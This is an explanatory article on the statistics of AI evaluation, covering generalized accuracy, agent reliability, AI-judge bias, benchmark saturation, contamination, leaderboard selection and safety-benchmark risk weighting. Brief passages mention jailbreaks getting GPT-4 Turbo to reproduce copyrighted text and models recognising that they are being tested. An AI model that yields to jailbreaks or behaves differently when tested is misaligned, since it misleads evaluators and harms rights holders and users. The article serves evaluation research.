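These margins assume that the evaluator wants to know how a model would do on questions beyond those on the test. In February 2026, NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues as AI 800-3. The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark) from generalized accuracy (expected performance on the wider population of similar questions). Benchmark accuracy is enough in cases like Wang's example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions, but a company that wants a model to answer chemistry questions next year needs to know the model's generalized accuracy.

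The two estimates are usually close, but their uncertainty differs. Scores vary between questions because some are harder than others, and they vary within a question because a model may answer it correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Call the between-question variance B and the within-question variance W. For right-or-wrong answers they add up to p(1 − p). Harder or easier questions are no source of uncertainty about a fixed benchmark, since the set will not change. With k attempts at each of n questions, the standard errors are therefore

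Benchmark accuracy: √(W / (nk))

Generalized accuracy: √((B + W/k) / n)

Take a score of 90% on 198 questions and suppose, for illustration, that B is 0.06 and W is 0.03.

| Attempts per question | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.4 points | ±4.2 points |
| 5 | ±1.1 points | ±3.6 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±3.4 points |

More attempts per question can eventually remove the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy, but only more questions can substantially reduce the uncertainty in generalized accuracy. Liquid AI runs GPQA Diamond five times, which produces 990 answers. Treating these as answers to 990 independent questions would give a margin of 1.9 points, which is too wide for benchmark accuracy and far too narrow for generalized accuracy. Estimating W from the answers to a question also requires at least two attempts at that question.

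According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, the usual formula gave intervals for benchmark accuracy on GPQA Diamond that were much too wide. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could therefore correctly claim that its model beat a rival on the benchmark's 198 questions, even though the evidence did not favor either model on new questions.

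Keller and colleagues also propose estimating generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a technique long used in other fields. A simple version uses a formula based on an AI model's ability and a question's difficulty, which Desai and colleagues also used to compare benchmarks. The GLMM treats the difficulties as random draws from a distribution, often a bell curve, and estimates how spread out they are. It uses every AI model's answers to help estimate how hard a question is, so it draws on more information than a separate average for each model does.

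The GLMM's extra precision depends on more assumptions than averaging needs, as NIST acknowledges. If the questions' difficulties do not follow the assumed distribution, or if a question is hard for one family of models and easy for another, a simple GLMM could give misleading intervals. Evaluators can check some of the assumptions against the data, and a failed check may reveal a fault in the benchmark.

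Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on 22 leading language models, using GPQA Diamond, a set of reasoning tasks called BIG-Bench Hard, and a multilingual knowledge test called Global-MMLU Lite. For generalized accuracy, the GLMM's estimates were similar to the averages. On GPQA Diamond, the GLMM gave the narrowest intervals, averaging repeated attempts gave wider ones, and the usual formula gave the widest.

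The GLMM also estimates the difficulty of each question. Chemistry questions in GPQA Diamond were harder for the models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide, because questions labeled hard for undergraduates, hard for graduates, and expert-level all had about the same median difficulty. Different questions may be hard for models than for people, or the labels may be wrong even for people. In either case, an evaluator should not assume that a model that can answer the "undergraduate" questions has reached undergraduate level and no further.

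Splitting the variance can reveal differences between tasks with about the same average score. The tested models scored about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are logically valid. On the penguin task, the models were more consistent across repeated attempts at a question, and their results differed more between questions. Errors there are more likely to come from particular questions that someone could find and study. On the fallacies task, more of the error comes from inconsistency between attempts, so running the model again is more likely to change the answer.

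Whatever the method, generalized accuracy assumes that the benchmark is a random sample from a larger population of questions, which Miller describes as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. But people wrote the questions in GPQA Diamond rather than drawing them at random. The interval accounts for luck in which similar questions ended up on the test, but not for the possibility that a deployer's questions may differ in kind.

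### Repeated runs and agents

Inconsistency matters more for agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as searching the web or changing a booking. If an agent completes each task 90% of the time and its runs are independent, it has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of succeeding five times in a row. Another agent might always succeed on nine tasks out of ten and always fail on the tenth. Both have an accuracy of 90%, but the second agent's owner can send the tenth kind of task to a person.

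Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University built a set of twelve metrics to capture such differences, borrowing from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require browsing and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed data formats, and asked each agent how confident it was in its work.

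The ranges below come from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which combines both benchmarks. Every score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | What the metrics cover | Range across 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, actions and cost | 0.69–0.84 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | 0.43–0.84 |
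| Robustness | How much accuracy survives rewording, tool failures and format changes | 0.84–0.99 |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how severe the violations are | 0.77–1.00 |

For outcome consistency, the researchers take the share of successful runs on each task, p̂, and average (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks. An agent that grants the same refund request in three of five runs scores 0.04 on that task, while an agent that grants it in all five or in none scores 1. An earlier version of the formula wrongly gave zero to every task without a unanimous result. The corrected score is still slightly too high with only five runs, because an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0.

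Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. Some of these agents were less consistent than an agent with an independent 90% chance of success on every task, which would average about 0.71. High consistency can also result from regular failure. According to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku*, that model had an outcome consistency of 0.76 on τ-bench with an accuracy of only 20.5%. Results also depend on the task. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives an overall consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other.

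Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. Their overall reliability score, the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%. This comparison is weak evidence because even an agent that failed five in six tasks scored 0.69, which left little room to improve. Robustness was high for nearly every agent, which raised the average, while predictability varied widely. The individual metrics are better evidence. Calibration clearly improved in newer models, but on GAIA their ability to distinguish failed tasks from successful ones did not, and in some of the newest it got worse. Agents performed well when tools broke, but some did noticeably worse when a user reworded a request.

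The study's accuracy figures also have wide margins of error. A score of 80% on 26 tasks could have a margin of about 15 points for generalized accuracy, and running each task five times reduces only part of it. The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their output, to zero where they could. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise, since it changes the behavior being tested. Rabanser and colleagues accept that it may make agents look more reliable than they would be in normal use.

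Even so, repeated runs provide information that a single accuracy figure cannot. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the same researchers urged NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement in its guidance on benchmark testing. The draft had treated the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers also warned that errors in answer keys distort measures of calibration, because an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident if the key marks it wrong. When they removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, predictability scores rose for almost every agent.

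The overall score excludes safety because an average could hide a rare disaster. Safety is also the least directly measured dimension, since another language model, GPT-4o, read the records of each run and decided whether the agent had broken a rule.

### Scoring by human and AI judges

Evaluators use judges when no program can check an answer, as with an essay or a long conversation. People are slow and expensive, so another language model often does the judging. An AI judge has a sensitivity, the share of correct responses it accepts, and a specificity, the share of incorrect responses it rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how its errors shift the score:

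Expected score = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true accuracy + (1 − specificity)

If a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, a model whose true accuracy is 50% will score 60% on average, and one whose true accuracy is 90% will score 84%. Average scores are too high for models with a true accuracy below 75% and too low for those above it, so a real gap of 40 points looks like 24. Adding test questions makes the scores more precise but does not correct this bias.

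If evaluators know the judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can reverse the formula:

True accuracy = (score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For a score of 84%, this gives 0.54 / 0.6, or 90%. Evaluators estimate the judge's error rates by having people label some of the same responses, and the final interval must account for the uncertainty in those estimates. In one case Lee and colleagues worked through, it took about 200 human-labeled examples to bring the interval's full width below 10 points, even with unlimited test questions.

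A judge may also have different error rates for different models. Suppose two models are both 90% accurate, but the judge accepts 90% of the first model's correct responses and, because of their style, 95% of the second's. The first model will score 84% and the second 88.5%, and applying the same correction to both will not remove the gap. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises evaluators to justify any use of shared error rates, and warns that even modest leftover bias can put the wrong model ahead when two are nearly tied.

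Comparing a judge's verdicts with a person's seems an obvious check, but simple agreement can mislead for the same reason that accuracy does. Suppose two judges each reject 5 responses out of 100, and never the same ones. They agree on the 90 responses that both accept, so their agreement is 90%, although they have not agreed on a single bad response. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

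Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge accepts and rejects. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, so kappa is −0.05, slightly worse than chance. If four of the five responses each judge rejected had been the same, agreement would have risen only to 98%, but kappa would have been 0.79.

Many researchers skip this correction. In *Measurement Without Validity*, a critique of agent evaluations, Caban (2026) examined 55 papers and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Others used one that did not suit their design. Cohen's kappa fits when the same two judges put every item into unordered categories. On a five-point scale, plain kappa treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 the same as one between 1 and 5. Fleiss' kappa is a related measure for larger panels, and Krippendorff's alpha can be used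 for rating scales or missing ratings.

Caban estimates that about 80% of the papers used an unsuitable measure, an incomplete one, or none, but this figure is much less reliable than the count of 26. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different failings, and five of them contained no ratings to check. Caban and three AI models each coded the papers, and their estimates ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%. Their agreement on what counted as misuse was 0.549 on Krippendorff's alpha, below the minimum of 0.67 that Caban recommends even for exploratory work. They agreed much more closely, at 0.834, on which measure each paper had reported.

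Automated graders vary widely in how well they agree with human graders. Caban cites a study by Gurram in which two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.835. A program that searched responses for the expected words agreed with them at 0.049, barely above chance. A single AI judge reached 0.567 and a panel of three reached 0.432, so adding judges does not guarantee a better result.

Agreement measures also miss errors in fixed scoring rules, because a fixed rule always agrees with itself. τ-bench and SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, both score tasks with such rules. Caban gives the example of a rule that looks for "Paris" in answers about the capital of France and so accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is". Another study that Caban cites found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time on τ-bench's original airline tasks. To catch errors like these, someone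 has to check the rule against the purpose of the task.

Caban proposes a minimum alpha of 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system goes into use, and 0.70 for safety and fairness ratings. These minimums are conventions rather than cutoffs established by experiment. Some judgments fall far below any plausible minimum. When three certified psychiatrists rated AI responses about mental health, their alpha was −0.203, meaning they agreed less than chance would predict. In such cases, Caban advises keeping the threshold and accepting that nobody has yet defined the quality well enough to measure it.

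## How shared benchmarks lose their value

A benchmark becomes more useful as more developers adopt it, because people can compare more models with it. But wide use also makes it less informative over time. Models improve until nearly all of them get top marks, the questions leak into training data, and developers learn to submit or publicize whatever scores well. Faulty questions, which may have mattered little at first, eventually account for most of the remaining errors.

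### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when leading systems score so high that it no longer separates them. The research group Epoch AI designed its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, to last, but it saturated quickly. QbitAI's *The Last High Wall of AI Mathematics Has Fallen!* (2026), a Chinese news report, traces its history. Epoch released the first problems in November 2024, when older tests such as GSM8K were already saturated. More than 60 mathematicians had helped create the problems, and leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems. Most came from professors and postdoctoral researchers, who spent a few weeks on research and condensed the result into a problem that a program could check. The best score was about 5%, and Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. Fourteen months later,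 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

The scores in between come from QbitAI and two posts by Epoch AI, the benchmark's creator: *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Model | Tier 4 score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | about 5% | Original |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Revised |
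| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | Revised |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Revised |

The jump from 38% to 83% reflects both better models and a better test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7 in June 2026. If all 19 faulty problems had made the grader reject correct answers, a mathematician who solved every problem would have scored only 62% on the original set.

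Very high benchmark scores are a poor guide to differences in models' ability. In the formula that Desai and colleagues used to compare benchmarks, one more unit of ability raises a model's chance of a correct answer by 23 percentage points when its ability matches the question's difficulty. When its ability is already three units above the difficulty, the same increase adds only 3 points, from 95% to 98%, which random variation can easily hide.

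Tier 4 is also small. Epoch has published two of the 43 remaining problems and scores models on the other 41, so a score of 97.6% means 40 correct answers and 90.2% means 37. Even if GPT-6 Astra solved every problem that Claude Fable 5 did plus three more, which is the most favorable case for a paired comparison, the margin of error would be about 8 points, slightly more than the 7.3-point gap. The test can no longer establish which of the two would do better on new problems of the same kind.

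By contrast, Epoch's next test was too hard for most of the models it tried. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to write a proof or disproof that a computer can check. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. The other four models solved none, so this test could not rank them either. A benchmark separates models only if enough of its questions are near the limit of what they can do, and that limit has been moving fast.

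### Contamination

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems in Epoch AI's benchmark by October 29, 2026. Many of the solutions came in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Developers train models on text from the web, so later models may learn these proofs during training and reproduce them in the test. The presence of test questions or answers in training data is called contamination. Epoch plans to drop any problem solved before a model's training data ends and to compare all the models on the rest. This would keep the comparison fair, but as more problems are solved, fewer would remain, and those would tend to be the hardest.

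Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on a smaller dataset, can also cause contamination if that dataset overlaps with the test. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that nobody may notice because the model's training error falls and its benchmark score rises, just as they would if the model had become more capable. To tell the difference, a developer needs evidence from outside the normal training measurements.

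A developer who has the training data can search it for the test questions. *IronLLM* (2026), which introduces a set of compact language models, reports such a search. The developers looked for matching sequences of words and for passages with similar meanings, removed the affected questions from each benchmark, and compared scores on the original and cleaned versions. On most benchmarks the scores differed by no more than 2.5 points, and on several the models did slightly better on the cleaned version. Contamination seems to have had a small effect on these models' scores. However, the developers were checking their own product, and such a search can miss a thoroughly reworded question. A difference of 2.5 points can also be as large as the gap between two competing models.

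Outsiders usually cannot search a model's training data for benchmark questions, so they look for signs of them in its behavior. One way is to write new questions of the same kind and compare scores. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues that compared scores on GSM8K with scores on GSM1k, a newly written equivalent, and found gaps of up to 8% for some models. Another technique, membership inference, uses a model's behavior to estimate whether a particular text was in its training data. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) proposes comparing results across benchmarks to look for scores that became inflated after one benchmark's release.

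Evaluators can also withhold some questions from the start. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. If OpenAI's models had memorized answers, they should have done better on the 28. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of those and 50% of the withheld problems, and saw no evidence of memorization. It later reported 25% and 55% for GPT-5.4 Pro. But these results make it doubtful that the two groups were equally hard, and a difference in difficulty could hide a benefit from memorization.

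GPT-6 Astra's score is easier to interpret. Epoch removed only seven problems in the revision, so at least 13 of the 20 withheld problems should remain, provided that OpenAI has not since gained access to them. Astra missed only one problem, so it must have solved at least 12 of those 13 and could not have earned its score only by memorizing the problems OpenAI could see.

Finding that a question is contaminated does not show how much the contamination raised scores. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit that uses language models to look for flaws in multiple-choice tests, flagged as contaminated 45% of the questions it examined in MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge in many subjects. The flagged questions had an estimated difficulty of −0.42, compared with −0.06 for the rest, where lower numbers mean easier. By the formula above, a model that gets half of the unflagged questions right would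 get about 59% of the flagged ones right. Contamination may explain the difference, but questions that appear in many places may also be easier because they concern better-known facts. On two other benchmarks, the flagged questions were slightly harder than the rest.

If contamination raised every model's score by 3 points, the ranking would stay the same. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that inflated scores need not reorder a leaderboard, but that the same overlap between test and training data can affect models differently. When it does, the ranking becomes unreliable. That benchmark avoids the problem by testing how well models predict newly published text. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how contamination and saturation compound each other. Exposed questions become worse at distinguishing strong models from weak ones, so most of the useful information comes from the few questions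 that are still both hard and unexposed, but an overall average gives those questions no extra weight.

### Selection and gaming

A developer can improve its score even if no test questions have leaked. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. This is Goodhart's law, which people usually simplify to "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

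The best-documented case in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations rate players from game results. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another is expected to win about 64% of the votes between them, ignoring ties, and one with a 17-point lead about 52%.

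In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. They found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and then published only one. Meta tested 27 private versions on the site before it released Llama 4. The lead researchers acknowledge that they work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

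Choosing the best of many versions raises the published rating even if the versions are equally good, because each rating includes some luck and the highest one probably had good luck. If 27 identical copies each had a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tested two identical copies of a Cohere model on the real site. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059.

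LMArena, which operates the site, disputed much of the study in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped, so their ratings did not show a real difference. It said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had capacity for, under a policy published in March 2024. It also objected to a simulation in which private testing added about 100 points, because the researchers had themselves chosen how much the versions varied. LMArena estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes come in.

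LMArena is probably right about the simulation. Its result depends on the variation it assumes, and the study reports inconsistent gains, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The overlapping margins are a weaker defense, because a company that picks the highest of many ratings is exploiting chance variation. New votes remove the luck, but a model's launch rating may attract the most attention. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would label the rating "provisional" until 2,000 votes had been cast after the release.

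If the versions of a model really differ in how much visitors like them, the winner will keep its lead when new votes come in. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model, but whether it is the best depends on how well visitors' votes match what other users need. Singh and colleagues also found that when they raised the share of training data that came from the site from zero to 70%, a model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited gains on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. The result is still a good example of a model improving on a target without improving much elsewhere.

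Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that LMArena's first public reply did not address the unpublished results. If a company tests dozens of versions and one does well, the other versions' scores would also be informative to readers. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting companies to perhaps three private versions at a time.

Developers can be just as selective about which benchmarks they publicize. Suppose two equally good models take 20 benchmarks and each comes out ahead on 10 by luck. Each company can then publish an accurate table in which its own model wins every row. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, mentions in its opening scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on a reasoning test and 100% on a cybersecurity test. Readers who saw only the 98% would judge the model's mathematical ability very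 differently from readers who saw only its 3% on the Erdős problems, though both figures are correct. The choice of bias benchmark, such as BBQ, matters in the same way.

Selective reporting of successes is harder to detect without a fixed test. Epoch AI observes that the most impressive mathematical results have come from inside AI companies, which have disclosed little about how they got them. If a company announces that it solved five problems, outsiders need to know whether it tried six or six hundred. FrontierMath Erdős fixes its list of problems in advance partly for this reason.

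### Faulty questions

Faults in a benchmark account for a larger share of measured errors as models improve. Suppose 5 questions out of 100 have wrong answer keys, so correct answers to them get no credit. If a model scores 60, the faults cause only 5 of its 40 errors. If it scores 94, they cause 5 of its 6 errors, and a model that scores 95 has made no real mistakes.

Something like this happened to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. OpenAI (2026) noticed that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months and wondered whether the models or the problems were responsible. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six software engineers review each one. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 59.4% of these problems had serious faults in the description or in the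 tests that check the solution. Many of the tests required specific coding details that a working solution did not need.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, so 80.9% was much closer to the practical limit than it looked. OpenAI's other reason for abandoning the benchmark was that models had trained on the solutions. A model that remembers the original solution may pass an unreasonable test that a skillful model without that memory would fail. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, but later audited that benchmark too and estimated in *Separating signal from noise* that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

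Because reviewing every question by hand is expensive, Truong and colleagues at Stanford University use a statistical method to find suspicious questions. It compares questions in pairs. Let *a* be the number of models that get both questions right, *d* the number that get both wrong, and *b* and *c* the numbers that get only the first or only the second right. If both questions measure the same ability, *a* × *d* should be larger than *b* × *c*. Suppose that, of 80 models, 20 get both right, 5 get both wrong, 40 get only the first right and 15 get only the second right. Then *a* × *d* is 100 and *b* × *c* is 600, so models that get one question right are less likely than the rest to get the other right. One pair is not enough to tell which question is at fault, so the researchers average each question's correlations with all the others and send the 50 most suspicious questions to experts.

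The method needs varied models, because models with similar training may make the same mistakes. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations. The method also works poorly on questions that every model answers correctly, since there are no differences to compare. For saturated benchmarks, they suggest using a strong model to look for ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. When they had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 GSM8K questions, 98% of the questions it flagged were faulty.

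Stanford HAI's article *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) overstates the paper's results. It says that 84% of the flagged questions across nine benchmarks had faults, but that was the highest rate on any single benchmark. It also says that as many as one benchmark in 20 is invalid, but the paper's 5% refers to GSM8K questions. A high rate of confirmed faults among flagged questions also doesn't mean that few faults remain. On GSM8K, each statistical signal failed to flag some of the known faults, and the expert found 16 that an earlier revision had missed.

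Fixing the faults depends partly on finding people to do the work. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the researchers, described the reaction from benchmark creators as "mixed", according to Stanford HAI. Most agree that measurements should be more reliable, but they are often reluctant to commit to maintaining a benchmark after publishing it.

### Testing with secret questions

In sequestered testing, a neutral party keeps the test data and runs the evaluation so that developers cannot train on the questions. In a road map dated July 24, NIST (2026) sets out a new program of this kind called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Participation is voluntary and has two tracks. Data providers contribute an original dataset that others cannot access, along with a task to perform on it, and learn how well leading models do on that task. Model providers submit models and learn how those models compare with others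 on the same data and metrics.

NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes a program whose first three tasks concern quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in videos. The program started with results from a single model. In the first phase, NIST will add a very limited number of tests and models while it works out its procedures. In the second it will add a small number and widen the variety of tasks, in the third it will add a large number, and in the fourth it will keep adding more as needs change. NIST has set no dates for the later phases, which depend on its capacity and on how many organizations take part. It hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually.

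FrontierMath's history helps explain why the neutral party matters. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about it. NIST does not sell AI models, and it plans to publish each eligible model's scores with measures of uncertainty. Publishing scores would make it harder to hide a bad result, though the road map itself sets no limit on how many versions of a model a company may submit.

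Keeping a test's questions secret prevents outsiders from checking them for errors. Researchers found the ambiguous wording and wrong answers in GSM8K because its questions are public. Most of FrontierMath was private, and Epoch's revision in June 2026, 19 months after the first release, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. QbitAI reports that the review began after OpenAI, which had access to many of the problems, found more errors than expected. Epoch then used two AI models to screen for faults and had mathematicians check them. With a fully sequestered test, the public has to trust the host to find and correct errors. The host could publish a few sample questions, as Epoch did, or let independent experts review the rest in confidence. It could also release question-by-question results without the questions, which would let outsiders run statistical checks like those of Truong and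 colleagues.

Secret tests also cover few tasks. Each one needs an owner willing to hand over unpublished data and a host with the staff and computers to run it, which is why AITE began with three tasks while public benchmarks number in the thousands. NIST warns that people should not expect a model to perform similarly on new data and tasks. A hospital choosing a model to summarize patient records would learn little from its score on a secret test about quantum dots. Secrecy also cannot stop a model from recognizing that it is being tested, and it does not prevent saturation. Models mastered the private problems of Tier 4 in little more than a year.

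## From a test score to an estimate of real-world risk

Even a benchmark with clear questions, a correct answer key and no leaks measures only a failure rate. Risk also depends on exposure (how often the tested situation arises in use) and severity (how much harm each failure does). Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot gives dangerous advice on 2% of test questions about combining medicines. If one conversation in 500 includes such a question, the chatbot would give dangerous advice in 4 of every 100,000 conversations, or about two a month if the pharmacy has 50,000 conversations a month. If a hospital helpline used the same chatbot for 50,000 conversations a month, all about combining medicines, it would have about 1,000 cases a month. How many of these people come to harm depends on what they do next, which the test did not cover.

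### What safety benchmarks leave out

Engineers who certify a chemical plant estimate the probability of each dangerous failure and the severity of its consequences. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that most do neither. In 166 of them (79%), the main or only metric was the share of cases that the model passed or failed, so an insult can count as much as instructions for a weapon. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm, and only 14 of those justified their levels with support such as earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 relied on their creators' judgment or a language model's labels, or gave no reason.

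The benchmarks also concentrate on dangers that researchers already understand. Most of them, 170 of 210 (81%), test predefined risks in predetermined ways, such as with a fixed list of jailbreaks (requests worded to get around a model's safeguards). Another 33 search for new forms of a risk that researchers expect. Five cover problems that are well known elsewhere in machine learning but rarely appear in safety tests, such as poor performance on data unlike the training data. Only two look for dangers nobody has anticipated. Adjusting a score for exposure or severity can't account for a danger that the benchmark doesn't test, and only 72 of the benchmarks came with information on the risks they left out.

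Yu and colleagues treat their counts as indications of a trend because they sorted the benchmarks by hand. That caution seems right, since the reviewers in Bean and colleagues' study often disagreed about similar questions. But a recount would have to classify a great many benchmarks differently to change the trend.

### Weighting failures by how often they arise

To bring exposure back in, Yu and colleagues propose a simple formula:

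Calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × real-world prevalence

The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines, and the prevalence is the share of real requests that fall into the same category. The researchers took refusal rates from the safety benchmark AIR 2024 and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of about a million real queries to chatbots. Their main example is Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024 and is long outdated, so the numbers only illustrate how the method works.

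| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Harmful requests not refused, per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

(A table in the paper's main text swaps the refusal rates and results for the last two categories. The figures here follow its appendix, where they agree with the formula.)

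The refusal rates differ by at most 17 percentage points, but the results differ by a factor of about 1,000. Violence and sexual content are only 4 points apart on the benchmark but differ almost tenfold in the last column, mainly because people ask for sexual content much more often.

This weighting can change which model does best across categories, but not within a single one. In the same data, Claude 3 Opus refused an unweighted average of 85.1% of requests across the four categories, compared with 82.9% for Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. But Opus refused a smaller share of requests for sexual content, the most common category, so the formula estimates about 20,000 unrefused requests per million for Opus and about 13,700 for Llama.

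These results depend on how accurate the prevalence figures are. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is not a representative sample of chatbot users. A homework helper and a companionship app would each receive a very different mix of requests. The formula also assumes that a model refuses real requests about as often as it refuses the benchmark's versions of them.

Whether exposure matters also depends on the decision being made. Yu and colleagues tried a fuller version of their method on chatbot responses to American teenagers with mental health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. But the researchers estimated a "potential-harm burden" about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because they assumed that ChatGPT had 59% of the teenage users and Claude had 3%. A regulator deciding which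 company to inspect first has good reason to use the burden estimate, but a parent choosing between the two chatbots should ignore it, because the risk in any one conversation depends on how the chatbot responds, not on how many other teenagers use it. Yu and colleagues stress that the burden is not an estimate of how many people come to harm.

### Adding severity

Self-harm comes last in the table above, but a single bad answer about self-harm could contribute to a death, while a sexual story written for an adult may harm nobody. Yu and colleagues therefore add a third factor:

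Expected harm = failure rate × prevalence × severity

Their worked example is the yearly cost of copyright claims to a chatbot service with 1,000 daily users, who together send about 3.65 million queries a year. On a benchmark called HarmBench, jailbreaks got GPT-4 Turbo to reproduce copyrighted material 0.6% of the time. About 1% of WildChat queries contained a jailbreak. The researchers assume that 0.2% of violations lead to a lawsuit or a payment, and that a typical award is $31,591:

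0.006 × 0.01 × 0.002 × 3,650,000 × $31,591 ≈ $14,000 a year

They round this to $10,000 and present it only as an order of magnitude. Several inputs are stand-ins for numbers that nobody has. The 1% covers jailbreaks of every kind, because the share that concerns copyright is unknown. The 0.2% is the number of US copyright lawsuits divided by the number of takedown notices from copyright holders.

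The severity figure is probably too low for estimating expected cost. Yu and colleagues averaged past awards on a logarithmic scale, which gives a typical award, but expected cost depends on the ordinary average, which a few enormous awards pull up. If awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the spread they report implies an ordinary average about 13 times the typical award, and the expected cost would be nearly $180,000 a year. The benchmark supplied only the 0.6%, and even a perfectly accurate value for it would leave most of this uncertainty.

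### Harms too rare to appear in a test

A catastrophic failure can matter even if it is extremely rare, and a test may easily miss it. If a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, because any higher failure rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for small p

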